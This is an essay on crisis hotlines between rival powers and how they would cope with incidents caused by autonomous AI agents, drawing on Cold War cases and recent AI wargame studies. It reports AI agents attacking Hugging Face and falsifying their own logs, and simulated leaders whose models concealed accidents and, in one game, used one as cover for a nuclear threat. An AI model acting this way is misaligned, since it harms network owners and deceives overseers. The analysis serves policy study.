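Johnson's message was not the whole truth. The editors' notes to Martin's *Telegram From the Commander of the Sixth Fleet* (1967) quote an earlier order authorising "whatever force required" to defend the ship. The fleet had recalled its strike aircraft about twenty minutes before the time Davis gives for the message. If Moscow had intercepted the order but missed the recall, it could reasonably have accused Johnson of lying.

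Later accounts of the episode also need checking. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions*, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told senators the next day that Washington had used the hotline when it thought the attack was probably Egyptian. But Johnson's message had already named Israel as the apparent attacker.

On 10 June Kosygin threatened independent action, "including military," unless Israel stopped its advance in Syria. Thompson checked the Russian original to make sure those words were there. The CIA's director, Richard Helms, tried to find out how far the Israelis had gone through friendly governments' missions in Damascus. Johnson's advisers debated whether Kosygin was testing them and whether too polite an answer would look like giving way.

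Johnson wrote a calm answer and also turned the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean. According to Harold Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*, Helms had pointed out that Soviet submarines would report the turn to Moscow immediately. The message left Kosygin room to back down, while the ships gave him a reason to think Johnson would not. Tension eased after televised proceedings at the United Nations showed that Israel had accepted a ceasefire, so events outside the hotline were probably the main cause.

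A year later, JTA's *Reader's Digest Reports Kosygin Hot Line Pressure on LBJ During Six-Day War* (1968) relayed a claim that Moscow had indicated it would risk nuclear war. In the passages Davis quotes, Kosygin warned of a clash leading to "a grave catastrophe" but did not mention nuclear weapons.

### October 1973

During the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, the United States and the Soviet Union sponsored a ceasefire that soon collapsed as Israel advanced around the Egyptian Third Army. Brezhnev protested over the hotline and in *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, where he wrote that the reason Israel had been allowed such "treachery" was "more obvious to you". His suspicion had some basis. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American records, says Secretary of State Henry Kissinger gave Israel a "virtual green light" to violate the ceasefire.

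*Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* proposed on 24 October that both countries send troops to Egypt. If Washington could not act jointly, Brezhnev wrote, Moscow would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally". The message, which came through the Soviet embassy, could have been pressure on Washington to restrain Israel or notice of an actual intervention. The Americans prepared for an intervention. Nixon was indisposed, so Kissinger and other senior officials decided to raise the nuclear alert to Defcon 3, according to Mosaic's *Newly Translated Documents Reveal the Extent of the Soviet Union's Escalation* (2018).

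The alert was the kind of costly signal Fearon describes, because it was visible to Soviet intelligence and dangerous to fake. Kissinger was milder in public, telling reporters that the United States did not consider itself in a confrontation with the Soviet Union (JTA, *Kissinger*).

Brezhnev's reply on 25 October spoke of sending observers, and Dobrynin (1973), in *Journal of A.F. Dobrynin*, recorded that Kissinger was clearly satisfied with it. Nixon later quoted Brezhnev's earlier threat back to him, in *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, as the reason for the American reaction. In the published translation of the original, Brezhnev made the threat conditional on a refusal to act "jointly", but Nixon misquoted the word as "promptly". The crisis had eased by then, but a day earlier the error could have made a complaint about cooperation read as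 an ultimatum to act quickly.

Historians still disagree about what the alert achieved. According to Mosaic's summary of translated Soviet documents, Brezhnev was exploiting the Watergate scandal to secure an Arab victory. The Nixon Foundation (2014), which has an interest in Nixon's reputation, says his administration read Soviet motives similarly. Some former Soviet officials later denied that their leaders had meant to send troops. The United Nations was also sending a force to Egypt, so Brezhnev's restraint does not prove that the alert deterred him.

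### General Milley's calls

General Mark Milley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, on 30 October 2020 and 8 January 2021, and told him both times that the United States would not attack. Milley told the Senate in September 2021 that intelligence had led American officials to believe that China feared an American attack. He said the defence secretary had directed him to make the first call, and the Chinese had asked for the second on 31 December, before the attack on the US Capitol.

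Li could not check this. An American general preparing a surprise attack would have said the same, and a chairman of the Joint Chiefs cannot bind the president. But China could look for signs of preparation, such as ship and aircraft movements, and would have found no invasion force. No attack followed, although nobody has published evidence that China planned to act on its fear. The request for a second call suggests that Chinese officers valued the line, that they were still worried, or both.

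The best-known claim about the calls comes from the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, who reported that Milley promised to warn Li if an attack was coming. Milley's account to Congress was less definite. He said he had told Li that tension would build before any war, that there would be many calls between the two sides, and that he would probably call too. Milley was defending his conduct, and the Chinese government has published no record of its own, so there is better evidence of what Milley said than of what Li believed.

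### The cyber channel of 2013

In June 2013, the United States and Russia agreed to use their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for messages about cyber incidents, to set up a telephone line between senior security officials, and to have their computer emergency teams exchange technical information. They mainly had in mind dangerous activity that seemed to come from the other country's territory, which closely resembles the problem an AI agent would pose.

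The United States used the link between the centres on 31 October 2016, eight days before its presidential election. It told Moscow that it had detected malicious activity against American election systems from servers in Russia and that interference would be unacceptable. Russia confirmed receipt the next day. After the election, it denied the accusation through the same channel, according to the *Washington Post*'s later reconstruction.

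The receipt proved that the line worked. Russia's denial changed little in Washington, because officials expected a denial whether or not Russia was guilty and had already blamed Russia publicly on 7 October. President Barack Obama later said that the United States had seen no further tampering with the election process after he warned President Vladimir Putin in person in September, before the October message was sent. His claim does not cover the stolen emails, which WikiLeaks kept publishing until the vote. The October message may have had some deterrent effect, but the public record offers no good way to test that.

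The United States also withheld most of its evidence to protect its sources. An American indictment named twelve Russian military intelligence officers and described their methods in detail, but not until July 2018, twenty months after the election. By then, prosecutors either could release this information safely or had decided that releasing it was worth the risk.

### What AI makes harder

Johnson knew where his carriers were, and Milley knew that he had no orders to attack. After an AI incident, the sender may not know the equivalent facts. OpenAI needed weeks and outside help to learn why its agents had attacked Hugging Face. An honest government might have to write, "Our company's agent did this and we do not know why", and a guilty government could send the same message to avoid blame.

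This weakens the earlier calculation. Suppose the receiver accepts that only half of innocent parties could supply evidence on the first day, while one in ten attackers still could. Evidence would then lower a 50% suspicion to 17%, and a lack of evidence would raise it to 64%, not 90%. Two governments could reduce the danger by agreeing beforehand how long an honest investigation usually takes.

An honest sender may still pass on false evidence. The agents in the Hugging Face attack had falsified some of their own records. An agent's log is a participant's own account of the incident, so investigators should prefer records the agent could not alter, such as traffic logs held by a network provider. If the receiver thought 45% of attackers could produce convincing records, the same evidence would lower its suspicion only from 50% to 33%.

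Identifying the model does not show who ran it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) recounts that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to defend itself, so an investigator who found traces of that model on the company's servers would have been wrong to suspect Beijing. A group in a third country can also run a downloaded Chinese or American model without telling its developer, and can choose the model so that the victim blames China or the United States.

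An intrusion by an autonomous agent may still be deliberate. Sentinel, a group that monitors global risks, reported that China-linked hackers had used a highly autonomous system of several agents. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* describes reports of Iranian and Chinese hackers using AI to expand attacks on critical infrastructure. A state could give an agent a broad hostile aim, let it choose the steps, and truthfully say that no officer had ordered the particular intrusion. If attackers learned to claim an accident as often as innocent parties did, the claim would not help the receiver tell them apart.

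### Proving who is calling

The receiver must first know that the message is genuine. In November 2008, during the terrorist attacks in Mumbai, a caller posed as India's foreign minister without the help of AI and threatened Pakistan's president. Pakistan put its air force on alert. In 2025 somebody used AI to imitate the voice and writing of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and contacted three foreign ministers. A convincing voice is now poor evidence of identity, especially if the call comes over an ordinary telephone or messaging service.

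Governments can protect a fixed line without relying on officers to recognise a voice. Each message can carry a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that the recipient can check with a matching public key. Officers can exchange the public keys in person. The recipient of an unexpected call can hang up and ring back on a number agreed in advance. A second officer on each side can confirm the most serious messages by another route, so that one stolen key or compromised terminal is not enough to pass off a false message as real.

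Authentication can prove that the Chinese foreign ministry sent a message, but the message could still be false if a company or the military gave the ministry a false report, so the recipient should ask who supplied the facts and who has checked them. Corrections also need to be authenticated, since an attacker who could not forge the first warning might try to forge its withdrawal.

### Evidence that governments could share

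The officers at each end of the channel will need evidence to show each other. The table compares four kinds that would reveal little about a model's design.

| Evidence | How the recipient could check it | What it would leave uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end times of the activity | Compare them with its own network logs | An attacker knows the times too |
| Affected addresses, including any the victim had missed | Inspect the machines | The sender might omit its most valuable targets |
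| Proof that the sender has shut the system down | Watch the traffic stop at a minute announced beforehand | Another copy might be running elsewhere |
| A technical contact on each side | Ask follow-up questions and compare the answers | The contacts might not have access to the full records |

The list of addresses is probably the most useful for judging intent, because an innocent government loses little by revealing every place its agent entered, while a spy agency would lose access it had worked for. Giving times and shutting the agent down help limit the damage, but they mainly show that the sender knows about the agent and can control it. An attacker could do both.

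A sender that is not ready to show its log can transmit a hash of it in the first hour. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the log, and it changes if anyone alters even one character. When the sender later shows part of the log, the recipient can confirm that nobody has rewritten that part since the hash was sent, but cannot tell whether the agent had already falsified it. The sender would hash the log in sections so that it could show only some of them, and the recipient could choose which ones to inspect.

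The technical contacts would need more authority over companies than either government now has. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, notes that no US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government. In China, many of the best specialists work at research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models, let alone its internal logs. The article puts the annual budget of the main US agency for testing AI at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. A contact with few staff and no access could pass on a company's assurances but could not confirm that they were true.

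### The case against showing evidence

Evidence that reassures a rival may also help it. Fearon gives the example of Japan before its war with Russia in 1904. Russia underestimated the Japanese army and might have compromised if it had known better. But Russian leaders would not have believed Japan if it had simply claimed to be strong, and a convincing account of how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. Similarly, an adversary could learn from a detailed log how an agent finds its way into networks, or how quickly the sender notices a misbehaving agent.

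This objection has limited force for the four kinds of evidence in the table. The recipient already holds half the record, because the agent was on its network. Matching times and addresses reveal little about the model beyond what the recipient could learn from its own machines. The sender can withhold the agent's instructions, its reasoning and any unrepaired software flaws. In return, the recipient can say whether the times match without revealing its full defences.

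A harder worry to answer is that an adversary will learn what a believable accident looks like. After seeing a few honest notifications, a military planner could prepare fake logs, a list of unimportant addresses and a well-timed shutdown before launching an attack. Letting the recipient choose which sections of a log to inspect would make this more difficult, since the planner would have to fake all of them consistently. Asking an outside network provider for its records would also make it more difficult. A state caught staging an accident would then find its next real one much harder to explain. That should deter a government that expects to need the channel again, but probably not one that has already decided on war.

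The problem is worst for military systems. If an agent built for espionage strays beyond its target, an honest list of the addresses it entered would expose the original operation. The government responsible could truthfully call the wider intrusion an accident, but it could not support that claim with credible evidence without admitting to the intrusion it had ordered.

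## When events move faster than the channel

Even a message the recipient would believe can arrive too late. Each step from the incident to the foreign leader takes time, but the equipment causes little of the delay.

### A time budget

Suppose an AI agent from one country starts disrupting a port in another, and the second government decides how to respond 12 hours later. The table counts hours from the start of the intrusion. All the figures are assumptions.

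| Step | Full explanation | Short first alert |
|---|---|---|
| The company detects the incident | 4 | 4 |
| The company reports it to its government | 6 | 1 |
| Officials clear the message | 8 | 0 |
| Translation and sending | 1 | 1 |
| Delivery to the decision-maker | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 22 | 9 |

The full explanation arrives ten hours after the decision. A faster line would not fix this, since the message would still take 18 hours if translation, sending and delivery took no time. Removing the clearance step would cut the total to 14 hours, and getting the company to report within an hour would cut it to 17, but the message arrives in time only if both change.

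With the short alert, the company calls a duty office within an hour, and the officer there sends a notice under standing instructions, without asking anyone for clearance. The notice arrives after nine hours, with three hours to spare. If detection took more than seven hours instead of four, the alert would be late too. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare intrusion, so an alert helps only with incidents that somebody notices quickly.

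An officer can send an alert without clearance only if it contains almost nothing that others would need to approve. The two governments could agree on the wording beforehand, in both languages, and leave blanks for the time, the affected network, whether the agent is still active, a telephone number and the hour of the next message. The alert would not name a cause or accept blame. An explanation would follow once engineers, lawyers and ministers had agreed on it.

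A government that had ordered the intrusion could abuse this arrangement by sending the alert after nine hours and promising an explanation after 22, which would gain it 13 hours. The recipient should therefore be asked to postpone only retaliation, which will usually still be possible the next day. In the meantime it can block the agent, disconnect machines and put its forces on watch. If the damage continues, the recipient has good reason not to wait.

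The 12 hours could also shrink to minutes if a government let software recommend or launch its response. In the example, nobody in the agent's home country knows about the incident for the first four hours, so no message could arrive in time, and the outcome would depend on what the software did.

### AI models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three large language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Each side also announced what it intended to do, but could then do something else.

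In 95% of the games, at least one side reached limited nuclear use or an option that Payne ranked above it. All-out nuclear war was rarer, occurring three times, twice because the game's random accidents had escalated a less severe choice. No model chose any of the eight options that involved conceding.

The 95% figure may overstate nuclear use, because two of the higher-ranked options are threats. The rules also rewarded escalation. A side gained territory by choosing a higher option than its opponent, and its most serious threats counted in full only after somebody had used a nuclear weapon.

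Announcements matched actions about 70% of the time. Claude's matched 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but once it moved to nuclear options, it usually did more than it had announced. An opponent who trusted it because of its earlier honesty would have been wrong when the stakes were highest. Two governments that exchange routine notices face a similar risk, because a good record is easy to build in quiet months.

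The accidents in Payne's game are the closest parallel to an AI incident. Each nuclear-level choice had a 5% to 15% chance of going further than the player intended, and only that player knew when it had. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The models could have admitted them in a public statement, and their instructions prompted them to consider doing so, but no model admitted one. Their opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. In one game, Claude treated its own undisclosed accident in its written reasoning as useful cover for a deliberate nuclear threat.

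Time pressure seems to have mattered too. GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of those with one. Payne cautions that the deadline scenarios also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole increase.

A larger study from August 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues gave 151 written scenarios to eight American and Chinese models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

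The two studies count different things, which explains part of the gap. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so each contained about 31 decisions. If every decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. The rules of Payne's games and the hostile opponent may account for much of the remaining gap.

Inconsistent answers may matter more than the average answer to a government that uses such a model as an adviser. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times. The models gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% they mixed nuclear and non-nuclear choices, so an official who asked again could get the opposite advice. The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for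 the United States.

The language of a prompt can also change a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same crisis and the same nine rounds of history, varying only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. If Chinese had a similar effect, Washington and Beijing could ask the same model about the same incident and get different advice.

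Earlier work raised the same worries. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, described a wargame with human players in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five language models each run eight simulated countries for 14 days. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly.

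Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, rebuilt that game with one small model. Instructing the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%. Making its output less random cut the score by 48%. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature. But if fewer than 50 words of instructions can change a model's behaviour this much, a rival cannot predict the model's advice just from knowing which one a government uses.

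### What the simulations leave out

These experiments show how particular versions of a model answer particular instructions, which is useful to an official who might rely on one of those models. They can't show how likely a government is to escalate, because leaders can fear for their own lives, consult allies, or refuse to decide until they know more. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. Payne cites one earlier study that did, by Lamparth and colleagues, which found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. Payne's 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and he expected newer versions to replace all three models he tested soon.

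None of these AI simulations gave the players a dedicated crisis channel. In Payne's game, according to his detailed account of the turns, each side saw the other's announcement only after both had acted. Jensen and colleagues gave players no option to signal privately or ask for more information. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the countries in Rivera's game could send messages, but only as one of 27 available actions.

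One experiment does test communication, in a much simpler setting. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had pairs of models choose repeatedly between attacking and doing nothing. Without messages, 65% of games ended in an attack. When players could post public, non-binding messages, 42.5% did. But nearly all the attacks came in the first round, before either player had read a message, so most of the reduction must have come from the possibility of exchanging messages or from the changed instructions, rather than from what the messages said.

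The simulations therefore do not show whether a private, authenticated warning would have stopped an accident from escalating. Researchers could test this by adding a channel for such warnings to Payne's game, then varying how late the warning arrives and whether it comes with evidence.

### Rules that apply before anyone calls

Some measures, such as a limit on autonomous response, take effect before an incident and so use none of the 12 hours. Each government could let its defensive software block traffic and isolate its own machines, but require a person to approve any action against systems in the other country. This limit would be more precise than the unwritten Shenzhen understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions.

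Such a limit would be hard to verify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that nobody can currently check whether an advanced model will make decisions that cause catastrophic escalation. A government could at least see whether a counterattack reached its networks within seconds, which would suggest that no person had approved it. This evidence would come after the damage, but it could support a complaint.

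Governments could also announce risky tests in advance. If OpenAI had been required to give notice of its July test of hacking skills, with dates and a contact, the victim's government would have had an obvious place to call when the intrusion began. But the notice would reveal that a company had a model worth testing, and a spy agency could time an operation to coincide with somebody else's test.

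The best model for such rules is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. American and Soviet warships and aircraft had been harassing each other at close range, and some had collided. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to FAS. The negotiators needed only two sessions of nine days each. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, credits the naval staffs, who treated the talks as a practical matter and kept them out of politics. The agreement took effect on 25 May 1972, the day it was signed, according to the State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas*.

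Its main rules are simple:

- Ships watching the other side's ships must stay far enough away to avoid a collision and must not hamper them.
- Crews must not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, and pilots must not make mock attacks on them.
- Ships operating close together must use agreed signals to show what they intend to do.
- Each side must, as a rule, give three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.
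- The two sides exchange information about incidents through the naval attachés in their embassies.
- Officers meet every year to review how the agreement is working.

A 1973 protocol to the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships, as FAS notes. The agreement governed conduct that the other side could see, not the size or weapons of either navy. An American captain who saw a Soviet ship's guns pointing away from him had some reassurance within seconds, without calling Washington.

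The rules did not end harassment. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days against the USS *Harlan County*, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. Navy officials protested to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington. After two more incidents, the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review due in Moscow on 12 May, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022). The agreement gave the Americans specific rules to cite and someone to complain to, but political anger could still delay the annual review.

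A later US–Soviet agreement comes closer to the problem of AI agents. The preamble of the United Nations' *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* (1990), a treaty signed in June 1989, refers to reducing the possibility of incidents between the two countries' armed forces. The treaty covers harmful interference with military command and control networks, as well as accidental entry into the other country's territory. It is a precedent for rivals agreeing to restrict interference with each other's networks while both continue to spy.

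China and the United States took longer to agree on rules. Their defence ministries set up consultations on maritime safety in January 1998, but the arrangement had no comparable code of conduct and did not prevent the collision off Hainan three years later. They adopted rules for encounters at sea and in the air only in 2014 and 2015.

### The autonomous incidents agreement

In a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed applying the 1972 approach to autonomous military systems. Their "international autonomous incidents agreement" would focus on uncrewed aircraft and vessels, and aims to prevent accidental escalation and reduce doubt about how far a human intended what a machine did. If a crewed ship cuts across another's bow, the other captain can assume that someone gave the order. If an uncrewed boat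 does the same, the cause could be an order, a fault or a response its designers never expected.

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether the idea was feasible. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* reports that one participant at the resulting workshop guessed the group had spent more hours on such measures that day than anyone had before. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) then examined measures for uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific. It noted that most militaries have relatively little experience operating these systems, so officers may not yet know what normal behaviour looks like. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* has since revived the proposal as a possible step for the United States and China. No two governments have announced such an agreement.

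War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, cites scenario exercises indicating that confidence-building measures may not work in a full-blown crisis. The exercises also indicate that uncrewed systems could themselves help stability at that point, for example because shooting one down kills nobody. This objection suggests that the rules would help most earlier, by stopping a minor accident from becoming a crisis.

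The naval approach would need changes for the kind of agent that broke into Hugging Face. A warship flies a flag, but an AI agent on a foreign network usually carries no sign of who runs it. Companies could give their agents a signed identifier for investigators to read, but a spy agency would never do so, and an agent that had escaped its controls might lose or remove it. The navies also commanded the ships they made promises about, whereas the US and Chinese governments would be making promises about software owned mostly by companies.

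### When the incident damages the line

An AI incident can damage the networks the channel runs on. An agent that disables a telecommunications company or a power grid might cut off the warning about itself. A spare route helps only if it does not fail for the same reason as the main one. Suppose two routes each have a 5% chance of failing during a crisis. If the failures are independent, both will be down only 0.25% of the time. If there is also a 1% chance of a fault that takes out both, such as a flaw in shared software, the figure rises to about 1.25%. Most of the risk then comes from the shared fault, so a third route using the same software would add little protection.

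CATALINK is a proposal for a more robust kind of hotline. The Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) set it out after a workshop on communicating during a nuclear crisis. Its designers wanted "radical simplicity", with as few components as possible, because every component can fail or give an attacker a way in. The system would add to existing hotlines, not replace them. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit that now runs the project, describes three parts:

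- The Puck is a simple, dedicated device on which a leader or official would write and read text messages.
- The Broker connects the Puck to the network and chooses a path for each message.
- The ROCCS is a permanently active worldwide mesh network, in which messages can travel by many routes and on several radio frequencies. If one relay fails, the message can go round it.

Anyone could inspect the project's designs, so neither China nor the United States would have to trust the other's equipment. An inspector would still have to confirm that a particular Puck had been built to the published design. Attackers could study the design too, but its designers are betting that a simple system with public flaws is safer than a complicated one with hidden flaws.

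CATALINK is still a proposal, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Why do we need crisis communications* describes what the system would do "if implemented". The institute's joint statement with the European Leadership Network says the project has moved past the conceptual stage and is ready for nuclear-armed states to evaluate. In May 2025 the institute announced Swiss and German support through 2027, and in February 2026 it held a workshop and exercise in Geneva, described in its *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026). No nuclear-armed state has announced that it will adopt the system.

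CATALINK is meant to deliver a text message within minutes. In the time budget, that would save less than an hour of sending, and perhaps some of the three hours of delivery if the Puck were on the decision-maker's desk. It would not shorten the 18 hours that the company and the officials take. It would be most useful when the ordinary line is dead.

The two governments could prepare for that case without any new equipment. They could agree to treat a dead line as a fault, not a hostile act, for a fixed number of hours. Each embassy could also keep printed copies of the alert form, with a standing instruction to deliver it by hand to a named office.

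## How an undisclosed understanding with a third party distorts a channel

A crisis channel can work as designed and still mislead the people who use it, because either government may have promised an ally or a company something that changes what its messages mean. A side understanding is a commitment or arrangement that one government makes with a third party and does not disclose to the other government. The third party is a state or company outside the channel that affects what the two governments say on it.

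A government's confidential arrangement matters to a crisis channel if the state at the other end, on learning of it, would interpret a message or a silence differently. Most confidential arrangements don't meet this test. For example, a rival that learned the secret price of a fighter aircraft sale would be no better able to judge whether an intrusion was an accident.

### What one side may have promised

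| The promise | Who does not know about it | What they misjudge |
|---|---|---|
| To give or receive military support | The other party, and often the partners' other allies | How strong a state is and when it will fight |
| To pass on what the channel carries | The other party | Who reads its messages |
| To withhold or delay notifications | The other party, and sometimes the duty officers | What silence means |
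| To concede something at a third party's expense | The third party, and often the public at home | Whether a protector still stands behind it |

Promises of military support can be vague. *Entente versus Alliance* (Niou and Zeigler, 2024) discusses ties looser than an alliance, like the Triple Entente, which linked Britain, France and Russia before the First World War. Such an entente contains no formal pledge to fight but does not rule out fighting. Its members can honestly disagree about what they owe each other, so a government that wanted to tell a rival about the arrangement might not know what to say.

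When a state secretly agrees to share a channel's messages with a third party, the other state's warnings reach a reader it did not intend. Suppose state B tells state A that one of its early-warning radars has failed, so that the extra patrol aircraft covering the gap do not alarm A. If A has agreed to pass such messages to an ally that is hostile to B, then B has told an enemy where its radar coverage has a gap. Once B suspects that someone else is reading its messages, even without proof, it will leave out the details that make a warning useful.

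A promise to withhold notifications makes silence less informative. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month of an incident in A's systems that affects B, and B expects A to report nine out of ten such incidents. After a month without a message, B puts the chance of an unreported incident at about 1%. If A has secretly agreed with a company to hold back half the reports it would otherwise send, the true figure is nearly 6%. A's duty officer may not know about the agreement, and can then tell B in good faith that there is nothing to report.

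Both parties to a channel usually know about concessions made at a third party's expense, while the third party does not. These concessions are therefore not side understandings in the strict sense, but a third party that discovers one has a strong reason to wreck the channel. Rivals do link their interests in this way. *A Plum for a Peach?* (2026) draws on Chinese-language sources and interviews with former American and South Korean officials. It argues that Beijing is readier to restrain North Korea's nuclear programme when Washington credibly reassures it about Taiwan, and tends to shield the North when it thinks Washington is eroding its "One China" commitment. Beijing and Washington can link the two issues without an explicit deal, and neither Taiwan nor North Korea has a say in it.

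### While the promise stays hidden

Hidden military support can cause a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid. For example, A and B might dispute a stretch of sea that they could divide in any proportion. The winner of a war would take all of it, but each side would suffer losses equal to 10% of the sea's value. Alone, A would have a 50% chance of winning. A secret partner raises that chance to 75%, but B still believes it is 50%.

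A expects to gain 75% of the stake by fighting, minus costs of 10%, so it will accept no less than 65%. B doesn't know about A's partner and expects 50% minus costs of 10%, or 40%, so it will offer A no more than 60%. No peaceful division satisfies both. If B knew about the partner, it would expect only 15% from a war after costs, and both sides would accept any division that gave A between 65% and 85%.

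| A's situation | Least A will accept | Most B will offer | Possible settlements (A's share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No partner | 40% | 60% | 40% to 60% |
| Partner B does not know about | 65% | 60% | None |
| Partner B knows about | 65% | 85% | 65% to 85% |

More generally, no peaceful bargain exists when

*p − q > c*

where *p* is A's true chance of winning, *q* is the chance B gives it, and *c* is the two sides' combined cost of war as a share of the stake. Here the gap in beliefs is 25 points and the combined cost is 20. A partner worth only 15 points would still leave a narrow range of settlements, from 55% to 60%. If a war would be more destructive, the two sides can reach a settlement despite a bigger secret.

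If state A has a secret understanding with a third party, making demands on the channel may not convince the other state that A can back them up, because a state without a partner could make the same demands as a bluff. A would have to reveal its partner to be convincing, and it has promised not to.

B could still ask itself why A is holding out. Debs (2020) sets out the puzzle in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*. One country's enthusiasm for war should dampen its enemy's, so it is hard to see how two rational governments could both be optimistic. Yet when Russia mobilised in 1914, its French allies and its German enemies both celebrated.

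Suppose B sees a 10% chance that A has a secret partner. If A has one, it always refuses an offer of 60%. If not, it refuses that offer 30% of the time, as a bluff. By the updating method used earlier for denials, a refusal raises the chance of a partner to 27%. B would then offer up to about 67%, which is enough for a settlement. But if bluffing works this well, states without partners will do it more often. Once they always refuse too, B learns nothing from a refusal. Its highest offer falls back to 62.5%, and the two sides cannot settle. Game theorists still disagree about how much of this holds when both governments reason perfectly.

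Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub tested the idea statistically in *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of War* (2016). They used secret alliances to measure private information, which researchers usually cannot observe, because a state with a secret ally knows more about its own strength than an opponent who can count only public treaties. They found that conflict was more likely to break out between pairs of states whose secret alliances gave them grounds for mutual optimism. This is a correlation, and some of the danger may have preceded the alliances, because a state that expects a fight has more reason to seek a secret ally.

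### After the other party finds out

When B discovers the understanding, it corrects its estimate of A's strength, but it also reconsiders everything A has told it. In the earlier example, a plain denial lowered suspicion from 50% to 40% because attackers were less likely than innocent parties to send one. After learning that A kept a secret from it for years, B may decide that attackers are just as likely to send a denial. B's suspicion then stays at 50% after a denial, even if A is telling the truth.

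Older messages lose their value too. Suppose B once thought there was a 50% chance that A was hostile, and then received five separate reassurances over several years. If a friendly A would have sent each one 90% of the time and a hostile A 60%, B's suspicion would have fallen to about 12%. If B now concludes that a hostile A was just as likely to send them as a friendly one, its suspicion returns to 50%. The secret promise is also evidence. Even if A has not moved any ships, B's suspicion rises to 67% if hostile states are twice as likely as friendly ones to make such a promise.

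Evidence that B can check for itself, such as a list of affected addresses, remains more credible than assurances after B discovers the understanding. Two governments that have exchanged only assurances therefore lose more from such a discovery than two that have exchanged evidence.

B should not necessarily discard A's whole record either. According to the formal model in *Costly Concealment* (2022), states can credibly reassure each other just by keeping up a cooperative outward stance, because a hostile state puts itself at a disadvantage by doing so while it plans in secret. It may, for example, have to give up preparations that it could make faster in the open. On this argument, years of cooperation are still some evidence that A is not hostile after B discovers the understanding, though weaker evidence than B had thought.

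How much of what A has said B should discard also depends on the secret. A hidden military promise to a third party gives B reason to doubt A's past talk of restraint, but little reason to doubt A's report of a failed satellite. A government that already suspects an attack may not make this distinction.

### Why states have hidden their alliances

Kuo (2020), in *Secrecy among Friends*, found that more than 80% of alliance ties between 1870 and 1916 were partly or completely covert, and that secret alliances were otherwise rare. Conservative autocracies dominated this period, although several scholars expected democracies to hide commitments most, on the theory that leaders do so to avoid trouble at home.

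Kuo argues that the pressure came from other allies. If a state has a secret partner and then signs a public treaty with someone else, the secret partner will suspect that it now ranks lower, so it pushes the state to keep later agreements secret too. Kuo tested this with a statistical analysis of pairs of states and found that states already in secret pacts were more likely to choose secrecy for later ones. The result held up in checks for several weaknesses in the data, including that states' decisions affect one another. A government that wants to tell a rival about one side understanding may therefore face objections from partners with no connection to that understanding.

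Counts of secret treaties leave out oral assurances between leaders and treaties that nobody has discovered. Kuo's *Following the Leader* uses a treaty dataset covering 1815 to 2003 and reports that secret pacts have been a negligible part of the world's alliances since the First World War, but it defines an alliance as a written agreement signed by official representatives. The decline of secret treaties is therefore weak evidence of how many informal understandings exist.

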